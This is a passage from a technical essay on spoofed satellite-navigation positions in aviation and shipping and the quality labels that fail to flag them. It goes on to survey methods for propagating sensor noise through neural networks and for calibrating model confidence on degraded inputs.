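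The label did fall in two other cases, which PNT Labs tracked with the Position Integrity Category (PIC), a measure related to NIC that runs from 0 to 14. In July 2025, an aircraft over Myanmar appeared for about four minutes to be more than 3,000 miles away, in airspace that Australia controls. Its PIC dropped from 11 to below 6 at times, and occasionally to 0. Near Townsville, Australia, in September 2024, an aircraft's PIC fell shortly before two false positions that lasted 15 and 30 seconds, and it stayed low for the rest of the flight.

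One likely reason for such drops is that spoofing often comes with jamming. *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, by Lo, Liu and colleagues, follows a small passenger jet that passed the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad in March 2025. The jet lost its position, then jumped to false positions inside Kaliningrad, lost those too, and finally recovered its true position. Jamming alone may explain a low NIC on a flight like that, and an attacker who could take over the receiver smoothly would not cause one. Lo and colleagues list changes in NIC and NACp as a possible way to detect spoofing, but they knew of no public spoofing map that used this method.

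Figures for whole regions are harder to interpret because they pool all the aircraft in an area. The *GNSS interference report* from Spire, a company that sells satellite tracking data, covers parts of Romania in October 2024 where at least 90% of messages had a NIC of 7 or higher while at least 5% had a NACp of 0. Spire calls this a classic signature of spoofing, but a few jammed receivers among mostly unaffected aircraft would produce the same figures.

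The evidence suggests that a low NIC is a good reason to doubt a position, but a high NIC only weakly supports it.

Information about quality is also lost between the aircraft and the ground. Felux and colleagues note that most passenger aircraft have been good at detecting spoofing and excluding GPS from their own navigation, because they can compare it with inertial sensors, which track motion without any outside signal. But most aircraft use only GPS for their ADS-B messages, so the transponder can keep broadcasting a position that the flight computer has rejected.

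### Finding spoofing from the positions themselves

Since the label is unreliable here, monitoring services look at the reported movement instead, as Raymaker and colleagues did for ships. In the Stanford method that Liu and colleagues describe, a Kalman filter estimates each aircraft's speed from its successive positions, and the software flags any speed above 650 m/s, roughly twice the speed of sound. A clustering algorithm then groups flagged positions that lie close together. If one aircraft's reported position jumps, its transponder may be broken, but many aircraft jumping to the same place suggest a spoofer. On 25 December 2023, Liu and colleagues found 154 flights that all appeared to be over one runway in Crimea.

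The first step, like the innovation tests used in sensor fusion, compares a report with what physics allows. False tracks are often easy to catch this way because their designers didn't have airliners in mind. Lo and colleagues describe circles near Smolensk that aircraft seemed to fly at about 200 km/h, close to the cruising speed of an attack drone and far below the roughly 900 km/h of an airliner. Barometric altitude, which comes from air pressure, gives another comparison. Its offset from GPS altitude normally changes gradually, so a sudden change is suspicious.

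A believable false track would pass this check, as it would with ships. Felux and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which also requires several aircraft to report the same false location, can't identify an attack that slowly steers a single aircraft off course.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

Widespread spoofing of airliners began in the autumn of 2023. Felux and colleagues counted between 1,000 and 1,500 affected flights a day from about May 2024. The number fell below 500 a day from about September, mainly because spoofers in the Middle East and around the Black Sea became less active. SkAI, the company behind the tracker they used, puts the total for 2024 at over 310,000 flights.

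Later figures are hard to compare with these. GPSwise's *Double the number of GPS spoofing overnight* explains that the tracker's count roughly doubled in February 2025 because its developers installed a better detection algorithm. *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft* (Romano, Lo and colleagues, 2026) found more spoofing events in 2025 than in 2024, but a smaller share of flight time affected. Two other counts include jamming as well as spoofing. A report by six European governments, summarised in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), counted almost 123,000 affected flights, which Travel Tomorrow places over the Baltic region in January–April 2025. In May 2026, Aviation News EU's *Modern Navigation Under Threat* reported about 900 affected flights a day worldwide.

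The effects of spoofing can outlast the attack. In *Air Traffic Operational Impacts from Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Interference*, a paper for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Jacobson observes that jammed flights recover once they leave the jammer's range, whereas false GPS data can spread through other systems on board. Felux and colleagues examined 397 flights from Europe to America that had been spoofed over the Black Sea in the summer of 2024. About 10% were still broadcasting severely reduced navigation performance when they entered oceanic airspace, thousands of kilometres from the Black Sea. On these flights, the label correctly alerted controllers to a receiver that had stopped working properly.

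Controllers on the North Atlantic check more than the label. OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people in flight operations, describes a flight from Abu Dhabi whose crew had to confirm their navigation capability before entering oceanic airspace because of where they had taken off. The departure airport is useful evidence because a spoofer can't change it. But the check also depends on crews answering honestly, and Patrick's *NAT actions on GNSS RFI* lists as an emerging risk that crews are reluctant to report interference because doing so may affect the service they get.

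False positions also set off false alarms. An airliner's ground proximity warning system compares its position with a map of the terrain, so a spoofed position can trigger a warning about a mountain that isn't there. Crews may respond by climbing abruptly. Felux and colleagues also worry that frequent false alarms wear down trust until a crew responds late, or not at all, to a real one. According to PNT Labs, crews who contributed to OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) described high workload and growing "spoofing fatigue", but this survey finding doesn't show how many warnings they ignored.

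### Ships send even less

The harbour watch gets a much poorer label. Lo and colleagues note that an AIS position usually comes with a single bit that marks its accuracy as high or low. The AIS standard sets the threshold at 10 m. A second bit records whether the receiver is using RAIM. A position with an error of 11 m therefore gets the same accuracy grade as one with an error of 5 km, even if the receiver grades both correctly. The spoofed tanker from the first section could easily appear at its false anchorage with "high accuracy" and "RAIM in use".

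Even without spoofing, a ship's broadcast can be wrong in ways that the bits don't capture. Near the Polish port of Gdynia, Lo and colleagues found a ship whose position barely changed over many reports and then jumped straight into port. They suspect that its GPS was jammed and that the equipment kept extrapolating from old data.

A missing position can also help locate a fault. AIS reports may be minutes apart, so the gap might just mean poor radio reception. But ships also send AIS messages that contain no position. If the harbour still receives those, the radio link works and the fault is probably in the ship's satellite receiver.

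### Why the evidence has to be independent

NIC, NACp and the AIS bits are all derived from the GPS signal whose quality they report. They detect degradation because noise and lost satellites leave traces in that signal. Someone who fakes the signal also controls those traces, so the labels can indicate good quality when the position is false.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this costs. Suppose 1% of the positions in some region are false, and NIC is 7 or higher for 98% of the true positions and 70% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a position with a high NIC is false is

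0.01 × 0.70 ÷ (0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.98) = 0.7%

A high NIC barely reduces the original 1% chance that a position is false, while a low NIC raises it to 13%. But if the attacker improves the spoofing until 98% of false positions also have a high NIC, the chance is 1% whatever the NIC.

Now suppose a separate system also measures the aircraft's position, and its measurements disagree with 95% of false broadcast positions and 0.1% of true ones. The chance that a broadcast position is false falls to 0.05% if the measurement agrees with it and rises to 91% if it doesn't. Improving the fake GPS signal doesn't change these figures, because the second system doesn't use the aircraft's GPS reception.

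Some systems check an aircraft's broadcast position by timing its radio signal. The signal travels 300 m in a microsecond, so the times at which it reaches several receivers depend on where the transmitter is, regardless of the position written in the message. With enough receivers, software can compute the true position from these times, a method called multilateration. In *Use of ADS-B to detect GNSS Interference*, Schaefer (2024) reports that multilateration immediately exposed the false circles near Smolensk. Aireon, which receives ADS-B by satellite, uses the same method and flags any aircraft more than three nautical miles from its broadcast position. PNT Labs credits this check with detecting all of its cases, though Aireon supplied the data and sells the service.

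The harbour could do something similar with two AIS receivers 6 km apart. If the tanker is in the channel, 1 km from one receiver and 6 km from the other, its signal reaches them about 17 microseconds apart. A signal from the false anchorage, which is roughly equidistant from both, would reach them at almost the same time. Comparing the arrival times can therefore show that the broadcast position is wrong, provided that the receivers' clocks don't both depend on the jammed or spoofed satellite signals. Two receivers aren't enough to locate the ship.

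On an aircraft, GPS can feed the navigation computer, the terrain warnings, the ADS-B transponder and even the cockpit clock. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Summary of Jamming and spoofing events in recent times* notes that redundant systems provide less safety than expected when one source affects them all. One separate input can matter a lot. When Romano and colleagues fed false circular tracks to a simulated F-16, it crashed only in runs where its heading also came from GPS. The simulated aircraft had no cross-checks between sensors, so we can infer little from this about how often a real one would crash.

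Authentication is another way to get evidence that the attacker doesn't control. Europe's Galileo satellites now send cryptographic codes that receivers can use to verify the navigation data. Felux and colleagues think this offers some protection, but the major manufacturers' aircraft still use GPS alone, and certifying new equipment takes a long time.

### Grading the source and the report separately

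Intelligence services have long used a label with room for independent evidence. NATO's version, often called the Admiralty system, gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its content:

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
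| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter reflects the source's history, and the number depends largely on how well the report fits with other information. If the tanker's AIS broadcasts have been accurate for years but radar now contradicts one of them, an analyst could grade that broadcast B5, meaning an improbable report from a usually reliable source. Neither NIC nor the AIS accuracy bit can represent that combination.

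People don't use the two scales as independently as the system requires. In a 1968 US Army study, Baker, McKendry and Mace found that most grades were matching pairs such as B2 or C3. The psychologist Michael Samet reported in 1975 that Army intelligence officers differed widely in the probabilities they attached to the same grade, and that the number influenced their judgement more than the letter. Matching pairs could sometimes be correct, since good sources tend to send true reports. But an analyst who picks the number to suit the letter will give the spoofed tanker's report a B2, and the label won't show that radar contradicts it.

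Software could instead assign the number by a fixed rule, such as giving a 1 only when a sensor that doesn't use satellite navigation confirms the position. Under that rule, relayed copies of the tanker's own broadcast would not count as confirmation.

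## Passing known input noise through a neural network

A quality label such as NACp gives the typical size of a position's error. A Kalman filter can use that figure directly as a variance, but most neural networks have no input for it. Engineers can still calculate how much a known input error makes a trained network's output vary, much as the GUM formula carries an instrument's error into a result. The calculation works reasonably well for moderate sensor noise, but it covers only the noise that engineers specify.

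### Why the network can't report the noise by itself

Suppose the harbour has a small network that estimates a vessel's length from the width of its radar echo and a few other readings. A healthy radar measures the width with a standard deviation of 2 m, and a radar with salt on its antenna with a standard deviation of 8 m. If both return 40 m and the other readings are the same, the network computes the same length for both, and training on those inputs can't make the two outputs differ.

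Images are slightly different because grain is visible in the pixels. Developers can train a network to output a variance as well as an estimate, and the variance may then respond to the grain. But this requires modifying and retraining the network, and the learned variance reflects whatever noise the training data contained.

The methods below work on a network that is already trained. Given a measured input x, an error e with known covariance matrix V, and a network f, they estimate the mean and covariance of f(x + e). The time needed to compute the exact distribution grows exponentially with the number of units. Exact computation is therefore feasible only for tiny networks, and every method below uses some approximation.

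### Linearisation

The simplest approximation replaces the network with a straight line near the measured input. If an echo 1 m wider raises the estimated length by 0.5 m, then the healthy radar's 2 m becomes an uncertainty of 1 m in the length, and the salted radar's 8 m becomes 4 m. With many inputs and outputs the rule is

V_out = J V Jᵀ

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input.

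Titensky, Jananthan and Kepner (2018), in *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Networks Using Extended Kalman Filtering*, derive this rule from the extended Kalman filter, a version of the filter that linearises curved functions. They treat each layer as a time step in which no measurement arrives, so only the filter's prediction step remains. Their network uses ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and return it if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Because the slope of a ReLU is 1 or 0, a layer's Jacobian is its weight matrix with the rows for units that return zero set to zero. On one image of a handwritten digit, with pixel noise of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the computed standard deviations came close to those from 5,000 noisy copies of the image.

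Titensky and colleagues also added a process noise Q at every layer to represent the network's own errors. With Q included, the output variance hardly changed when they increased the input noise. They had computed Q from how much each layer's values varied across 10,000 other images, which probably reflects the variety of the digits more than the network's errors. In the harbour, a variance like that would look much the same whether or not the radar had salt on it.

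Linearisation takes little compute when the network has few outputs. Computing J takes about as much compute as running the network once per input or once per output, whichever number is smaller, so a classifier with ten categories needs the equivalent of about ten runs.

### Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo sampling does not require approximating the network as linear. The software draws random errors from the noise distribution, adds each one to the input, runs the network on each result, and computes the mean and variance of the outputs. This method works with any network, even one whose weights are secret, and with any noise that engineers can simulate.

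Sampling requires one run of the network per sample, and accuracy improves slowly as samples are added. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) compared sampling with exact formulas on a small network that estimates the health of lithium-ion batteries. The sampling error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples. For a single output with roughly Gaussian errors, 100 samples give a standard deviation that is typically off by about 7%. That would be accurate enough for a duty officer, but running a large network 100 times per frame may take too much computation.

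The measured image already contains the camera's noise, so each sample contains it twice. This makes little difference where the network behaves almost linearly, but near the boundary between two categories, the spread of the samples can differ from what repeated photographs of the same ship would give. The analytic methods have the same problem. The true value is unknown, so they also centre the error on the measured one.

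### What a ReLU unit does to noise

Sampling is unnecessary for a single unit, because the mean and variance have a formula. If the weighted sum entering a ReLU is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the output X has

E[X] = σ φ(μ/σ) + μ Φ(μ/σ)

E[X²] = μσ φ(μ/σ) + (μ² + σ²) Φ(μ/σ)

and its variance is E[X²] − E[X]². Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of that point.

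With μ = 0 and σ = 1, φ(0) is 0.399 and Φ(0) is 0.5. The mean is therefore 0.40, the mean square is 0.5, and the variance is 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34. An ordinary network would pass on a value of 0, which is what the ReLU returns for the average input. Linearisation also gives a mean of 0, and its variance depends on a convention, since the ReLU has no single slope at zero:

| Mean input (variance 1) | True mean output | True variance | Linearised mean | Linearised variance |
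|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3 | 1 |

Linearisation is accurate when the mean is several standard deviations from the kink at zero. Closer in, it can miss the noise altogether.

### Assumed density filtering

Assumed density filtering, or ADF, applies these formulas layer by layer. Each value in the network becomes a pair, a mean and a variance:

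1. For a weighted sum, the new mean is the weighted sum of the means, and the new variance is Σ wᵢ² σᵢ², where wᵢ are the weights.
2. For a ReLU, the formulas above give the new mean and variance.
3. The software treats the result as Gaussian again and moves on to the next layer.

The calculation takes two to three times as long as an ordinary run. It is this fast because step 1 assumes that the errors in different units are independent. They rarely are, since many units respond to the same pixels. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives an extreme example in which many units copy one input and the next unit averages them. With 100 copies, ADF computes a variance 100 times too small because it treats the copies as independent, the same mistake as fusing a radar track with a relayed copy of itself.

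In real networks the error accumulates with depth. *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta, 2018) compared this kind of propagation with sampling. In a small digit recogniser, the propagated standard deviation at the last layer before the class probabilities was 63–79% of the true one. In a network with nine convolutional layers, it was only 7%. At that ratio, a true standard deviation of 4 m would be estimated as about 0.3 m.

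### Stable distribution propagation

Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, went back to linearisation, which keeps the correlations. They centre the distribution on the network's ordinary output and use J V Jᵀ for the spread. They prove that for a single ReLU this is the best Gaussian approximation as measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the example with mean 0 and variance 1, their Gaussian matches the positive half of the true distribution exactly but places the other half below zero, although a ReLU can't output negative values. ADF's Gaussian has the right mean and variance but the wrong shape everywhere.

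The method also handles Cauchy noise, which resembles a bell curve but produces extreme values so often that its variance is infinite. The software propagates a width instead of a variance, multiplying it by the absolute values of the slopes. This approach might suit a radar that occasionally picks up a large wave.

On a small classifier with four ReLU layers, the computed distribution overlapped with the true one by 98% when the input noise was 0.1 and by 76% when it was 10. At the lower noise level, the overlap was 26% for propagation that ignored correlations and 81% for a Gaussian fitted to 100 random samples. Keeping the correlations is slow in larger networks. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier, one pass through a standard dataset took 251 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for a version without correlations and 10 seconds for the network alone.

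Petersen and colleagues also object that ADF changes the means, which they say leads to poor predictions in networks trained without it. But noise does change the average output, as the ReLU example shows. Shekhovtsov and colleagues found that under heavy noise the digit recogniser's ordinary output was 1.6 standard deviations from the true average, while the propagated mean was only 0.1 away. The true average may not be the better prediction, so the harbour could keep the ordinary output as its answer and use propagation only to estimate the uncertainty.

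### Factor graphs

A factor graph represents a problem as unknown quantities and the constraints that link them. Software finds the values that best satisfy all the constraints together and calculates the covariance of those values. In *Uncertainty Propagation through Trained Deep Neural Networks Using Factor Graphs* (2023), Daruna, Gong and colleagues wanted to represent every layer of ResNet-18 this way, including the connections that skip layers. This was computationally impractical, partly because the available software doesn't run on graphics processors. They instead used a graph that links four sampled inputs to one output, which in effect combines sampling with linearisation.

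Each method was scored by the distance between its covariance and one from Monte Carlo sampling, where 0 is a perfect match. With weak independent pixel noise, the factor graph scored 0.002 and the extended Kalman filter method 0.004, which was not a statistically significant difference. With strong noise, the factor graph scored 0.42 and the Kalman method 1.00. When a blur made the errors of neighbouring pixels similar, the scores were 0.03 and 0.50, respectively. The factor graph also did better on real data from a ground robot's motion sensor, scoring 0.004 against 0.033.

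### Exact formulas since 2025

Until recently, nobody had exact formulas for how the errors of two ReLU units vary together, so methods either ignored the correlations or approximated them. Thompson and McCrory derived the formula for networks with one hidden layer. Kuang and Lin derived formulas for several unit types, including ReLU and the smoother GELU, and for layers with skip connections. Their method keeps the full covariance matrix and is exact for a single hidden layer. In deeper networks, it treats each layer's output as Gaussian, as ADF does.

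For smooth units, Kuang and Lin prove that halving the noise's standard deviation reduces the error of their approximation about 16-fold, whereas the error of linearisation usually falls only fourfold. They also tested 36 networks designed to be hard to approximate. When the input noise was large, linearisation's error was typically about 340 times that of their approximation in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

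The Gaussian assumption can still fail. Suppose a hidden unit outputs either 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next unit switches on only when that output is above 3. The second unit never switches on. But a Gaussian with the same mean and variance (both 1) lies above 3 about 2.3% of the time, so the method predicts variation in the second unit's output when there is none.

Diamzon and Venturi (2025) reach a more favourable view of linearisation in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*. In a deep network that approximates a mathematical operator, linearised estimates stayed accurate even for large perturbations. They think this is because errors in individual units tend to cancel as they pass through the layers. The units were leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero. The two results don't contradict each other, because the networks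 were very different. An engineer would have to check linearisation against a large Monte Carlo run on the actual network, which is easy to do before the network goes into service.

Kuang and Lin's formulas don't cover softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities and sets the attention weights in transformers. This rules out nearly all language models and many recent vision models. Linearisation and sampling remain the practical choices for those models.

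### Adding the network's own uncertainty

Propagated noise is only part of the uncertainty, since a network can be wrong even on a clean input. *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza, 2020) combines ADF with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units. The paper argues that a network develops redundant ways of handling familiar inputs, so switching off some units barely changes its answers to those inputs but has a larger effect on its answers to unfamiliar ones.

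The software runs the ADF version of the network T times with different units switched off. Run t gives a mean μₜ and a propagated variance vₜ, and the total variance is

average of vₜ + average of (μₜ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. For example, three runs might estimate a vessel's length as 28, 30 and 32 m, with propagated variances of 4, 5 and 6 m². The sensor noise contributes 5 m² and the disagreement between runs 2.7 m², so the standard deviation is √7.7, or about 2.8 m.

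Loquercio and colleagues tried this on four tasks, with 20 runs per input in the comparisons. Three of the tasks used negative log-likelihood, a score that penalises both wrong predictions and wrong variances (lower is better):

- **Steering a car from camera images.** The framework scored −1.0. A network trained specifically to predict its own variance scored −1.1, but its steering was less accurate.
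- **Predicting how objects in a video will move.** The framework scored 4.07 and the best alternative 5.28. This is the source of the 23% improvement that the paper advertises.
- **Recognising objects in small photographs.** The framework scored 2.65, compared with 4.79 for dropout alone and 15.2 for a method that only propagates input noise.
- **Flying a simulated drone.** A network corrected the drone's physics model, and the software ignored the correction whenever the uncertainty exceeded five times its usual average. This reduced the tracking error by 8% on a figure-of-eight course and 2% on a circle.

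The framework needs no retraining and processed about ten images a second, fast enough for the harbour. But the steering and video tests assumed the same noise level for every frame, so they don't show that the reported uncertainty grows by the right amount when a camera degrades. It may not, because ADF tends to understate noise in deep networks. The good scores don't rule this out, because Loquercio and colleagues chose the dropout rate to maximise likelihood, and a higher rate can compensate for sensor noise that ADF has understated. Kuang and Lin similarly warn that training networks with uncertain weights can hide errors in the propagation.

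*Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) gives a linearised alternative for networks that use their own output as the next input, for example to predict a ship's track minute by minute. The output covariance has one term for the input's uncertainty, one for the uncertainty in the network's weights, and two for how the two vary together. The last two terms matter after the first step, because the same uncertain weights produced the input.

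### When sensor noise shows up as model uncertainty

Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich (2024), in *Unified Uncertainties*, found that sensor noise and model uncertainty don't separate cleanly. This makes it harder to show an overseer the two separately, which would be useful because their remedies differ. They trained small networks to distinguish two crescent-shaped groups of points, then increased the input noise from 0.25 to 1.0. With linearised propagation, the part labelled as input uncertainty barely changed, while the part labelled as model uncertainty grew. They conclude that noise in the input becomes model uncertainty in the output.

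Some of this may be due to how the terms are defined. Their definitions appear to count the average propagated variance as model uncertainty, whereas Loquercio and colleagues count it as sensor noise. But noise can also push an input into a region where the network had few training examples, and the outputs of runs with different units switched off will differ more there. The disagreement term in Loquercio and colleagues' formula therefore depends on sensor noise too.

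Harbour staff who saw high model uncertainty might collect thousands of new training examples when the antenna only needed cleaning. A simple safeguard is to run the calculation twice, once with the real noise variance and once with it set to zero. The difference between the two totals is the effect of the noise, even if the system labels it model uncertainty.

### Training a network to use the noise level

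Another option is to give the network the size of the error as an extra input and train it on noisy data. *Uncertainty Propagation within Chained Models for Machine Learning Reconstruction of Neutrino-LAr Interactions* (Douglas, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) tests this on one link in a chain of neural networks used in particle physics. Early networks in the chain group the charge in a detector into fragments. A later network decides which fragments belong to the same shower of particles and which fragment started it.

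Douglas and colleagues added random errors of 10–30% to the later network's inputs. They trained 50 networks that also received the size of each error and 50 that received a constant instead. Receiving the error sizes raised accuracy in matching fragments from 84.6% to 86.4%, which removed about one mistake in nine. Accuracy in finding the first fragment rose only from 92.3% to 92.8%.

The informed networks were more confident than the blind ones but no better calibrated. The blind networks had trained on the same mixture of noise, so they could learn the right confidence on average, which is all a pooled calibration test requires. Supplying the noise level was also easy in this test, because Douglas and colleagues had created the noise and knew its size. In a working chain, the earlier network would have to estimate its own errors, and any mistake in that estimate would be passed to the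 later one.

### Where propagation fails

**Unknown noise.** If the assumed input noise is wrong, the propagated uncertainty is wrong too, as in a Kalman filter. If the harbour's software still assumes 2 m of noise for the salted radar, the linearised uncertainty in the vessel's length is a quarter of what it should be.

The black camera frame is a worse case, because even the correct noise level doesn't help. Propagation measures only how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Suppose the pixel noise is two grey levels and the classifier returns "fishing vessel" for almost any black image. Adding the noise won't change the label, so every method in this section gives a low uncertainty.

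**Non-Gaussian noise.** Linearisation needs only the covariance of the errors to compute the covariance of the output, and Diamzon and Venturi use it with uniformly distributed noise. But turning the result into a 95% range requires knowing the shape of the distribution, and the errors caused by a raindrop on the lens or a frame half lost in transmission are far from Gaussian. Sampling can handle such faults if somebody can simulate them realistically.

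**Correlated pixel errors.** Vibration, haze and image compression affect neighbouring pixels together. As with repeated radar sweeps, averaging then removes less error than it would if the errors were independent. A full covariance matrix would capture the correlation, but it has about 2.5 billion entries for a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels. Engineers therefore need a simpler description, such as the blur that Daruna and colleagues used.

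Linearisation can be very inaccurate when the input errors are large, because a straight line has no limits and most outputs do. Kuang and Lin give the example of a unit that computes the sine of its input. If the input has mean 0 and variance 9, linearisation gives an output variance of 9, but the true variance is 0.5 because a sine stays between −1 and 1.

Text such as a briefing or a ship's name has no natural variance. Language models convert words into lists of numbers, and Gaussian noise could be added to those, but most of the results wouldn't correspond to any text. Sampling works better where the text contains a measurement. The harbour could use the radar track's covariance to draw ten positions, write each into the same prompt, and see whether the language model's advice changes. It would also have to run the unchanged prompt ten times, since a language model can give different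 answers to identical text. Sampling doesn't help with a missing page or a false report, because nobody has a distribution of the alternatives to draw from.

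## Whether model confidence falls when inputs get worse

Noise propagation works only if someone specifies the noise in advance. Using the confidence that a model already attaches to its answers would be simpler. That confidence usually falls when the input gets worse, but by much less than accuracy does. Developers can correct a model's confidence on ordinary data, but the correction rarely holds on badly degraded data.

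### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* tested in 2017, divides a classifier's scores for the categories by one number, T, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zₖ is the score for category k. Suppose the harbour classifier's scores for a photograph are 3 for "fishing vessel", 1 for "tug" and 0 for "yacht". Its confidence in "fishing vessel" is 0.84 if T is 1, 0.63 if T is 2, and 0.98 if T is 0.5. The label stays the same, because dividing by a positive number keeps the scores in order.

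After training, developers run the classifier on labelled examples it hasn't trained on, often a few hundred, and choose the T that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall. If the classifier averages 90% confidence on clear photographs but only 80% of its labels are right, the chosen T is above 1 and lowers the average confidence to about 80%.

After that, T is fixed. The formula uses only the scores, so a black frame that produces the same scores as a clear photograph gets the same confidence. If the classifier is right on 30% of dark frames and its scores are similar to those on clear nights, the officer still sees a confidence of about 80%. A higher T would correct the confidence on dark frames but make it far too low on clear nights.

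A correction fitted on good data can also raise the confidence of wrong answers. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one dataset and tested them on X-rays from another hospital system. The networks were slightly underconfident on the 202 images used to fit the temperatures, so every T was between 0.75 and 0.82. On the second dataset, the correction raised the average confidence of wrong answers for both networks and both conditions tested. For one network's predictions of fluid around the lungs, this average rose from 0.72 to 0.76, while the ECE stayed at 0.18.

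That rise was inevitable, because on a yes-or-no question any T below 1 makes every answer more confident, whether right or wrong. A temperature fitted on one hospital's images did not consistently improve ECE at the other, which is the more informative result.

### Real changes of scanner, place and population

Research on this problem usually starts from a large 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that, in this comparison, corrections applied after training fell short when inputs differed from the training data, while ensembles stayed calibrated. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that calibration got worse even where accuracy was partly preserved.

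An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose probabilities the software averages. On a clear photograph, three networks might give "fishing vessel" probabilities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.97, which average 0.95. In fog they might give 0.90, 0.50 and 0.25, which average 0.55. The confidence falls because the networks disagree about an unfamiliar image. But if all three have learned to label black frames as fishing vessels, averaging won't lower the confidence on those frames.

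Many later studies used artificially corrupted images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied real shifts instead. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including wildlife photographs, mammograms, retina scans and tissue slides. The shifted test images came from other scanners, places or populations, or from laboratories with different staining methods.

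Fine-tuning a foundation model (a network already trained on a very large general collection of images) gave much better calibration than training from scratch, on both normal and shifted images. A comparison of models of different sizes suggested that the improvement came from the earlier training rather than model size.

Ensembles of three networks also improved calibration, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models improved it most. Fitting a temperature for each network before averaging worked better on shifted images, while fitting one temperature after averaging worked better on normal ones.

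Roschewitz and colleagues found that, for single networks, the most effective step was to add unrelated images to the set used to fit the calibration correction. They used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images. This improved calibration under shift even for medical scans, which look nothing like textures. With the photographs added, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shift. In ensembles, however, the photographs often made calibration worse.

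On five of the eight tasks, methods that reduced calibration error on shifted images tended to increase it on normal ones. This effect was clearest with the texture photographs. For temperature scaling, the likely reason is that a classifier of ships has no right answer for a photograph of a texture, so including such photographs raises T. A higher T lowers confidence on every image, clear or foggy. This might be acceptable in a harbour with fog on most nights, but in one with ten foggy nights a year, the officer would soon learn that "70%" usually means 90%, and would then misread it in fog.

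Developers can also discourage overconfidence during training. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct category slightly below 100%. Roschewitz and colleagues used a setting that, with five categories, makes the target 96% for the correct category and 1% for each of the others. They combined this with a term that rewards less concentrated probabilities. Among networks trained from scratch and left uncorrected, the combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks.

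Some overconfidence appears only late in training. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that one image classifier was best calibrated after 60 of its 200 passes through the training data. After that, its accuracy improved only slightly, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose. The paper's method saves a copy of the early network and penalises the final network if its probabilities move too far from the copy's.

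### Why two recent studies disagree

Some recent image models seem to avoid the problem. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer models with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on 95 corrupted versions of it. The newer models were underconfident on normal photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. As the corruption got worse, the older models' ECE rose and the newer models' fell.

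A falling ECE doesn't mean that the newer models' confidence fell by the right amount. Suppose a classifier is 77% confident and 86% accurate on clear photographs, and 72% confident and 75% accurate in fog. Its confidence has dropped by 5 points and its accuracy by 11, yet the gap between them has shrunk from 9 points to 3 because the classifier was underconfident to begin with. Temperature scaling corrects that underconfidence by raising confidence on clear photographs to 86%, but confidence in fog might then be 81%, which is 6 points too high. Hekler and colleagues observed this effect in a model called EVA, where temperature scaling increased ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of corruption.

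Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) got much worse results with satellite images in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on top of each one without changing the encoder. On clear images, the average ECE was below 0.04. They then added synthetic clouds at five levels. At the third level, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34, and temperature scaling did not lower the ECE. It went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the eight encoders trained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the general-purpose encoders.

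Other methods did only slightly better. Ensembles of five classifiers reduced the error somewhat at the third level, but for one encoder they increased it under the heaviest cloud. All five classifiers used the same encoder and differed only in their random starting point and training order, so their predictions probably varied less than those of the separately trained networks in Roschewitz and colleagues' ensembles. A Gaussian-process classifier, which computes a distribution over many possible classifiers, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

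Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree:

- **Starting point.** The newer ImageNet models were underconfident on normal images. The satellite models were already close to calibrated, so they had little reserve.
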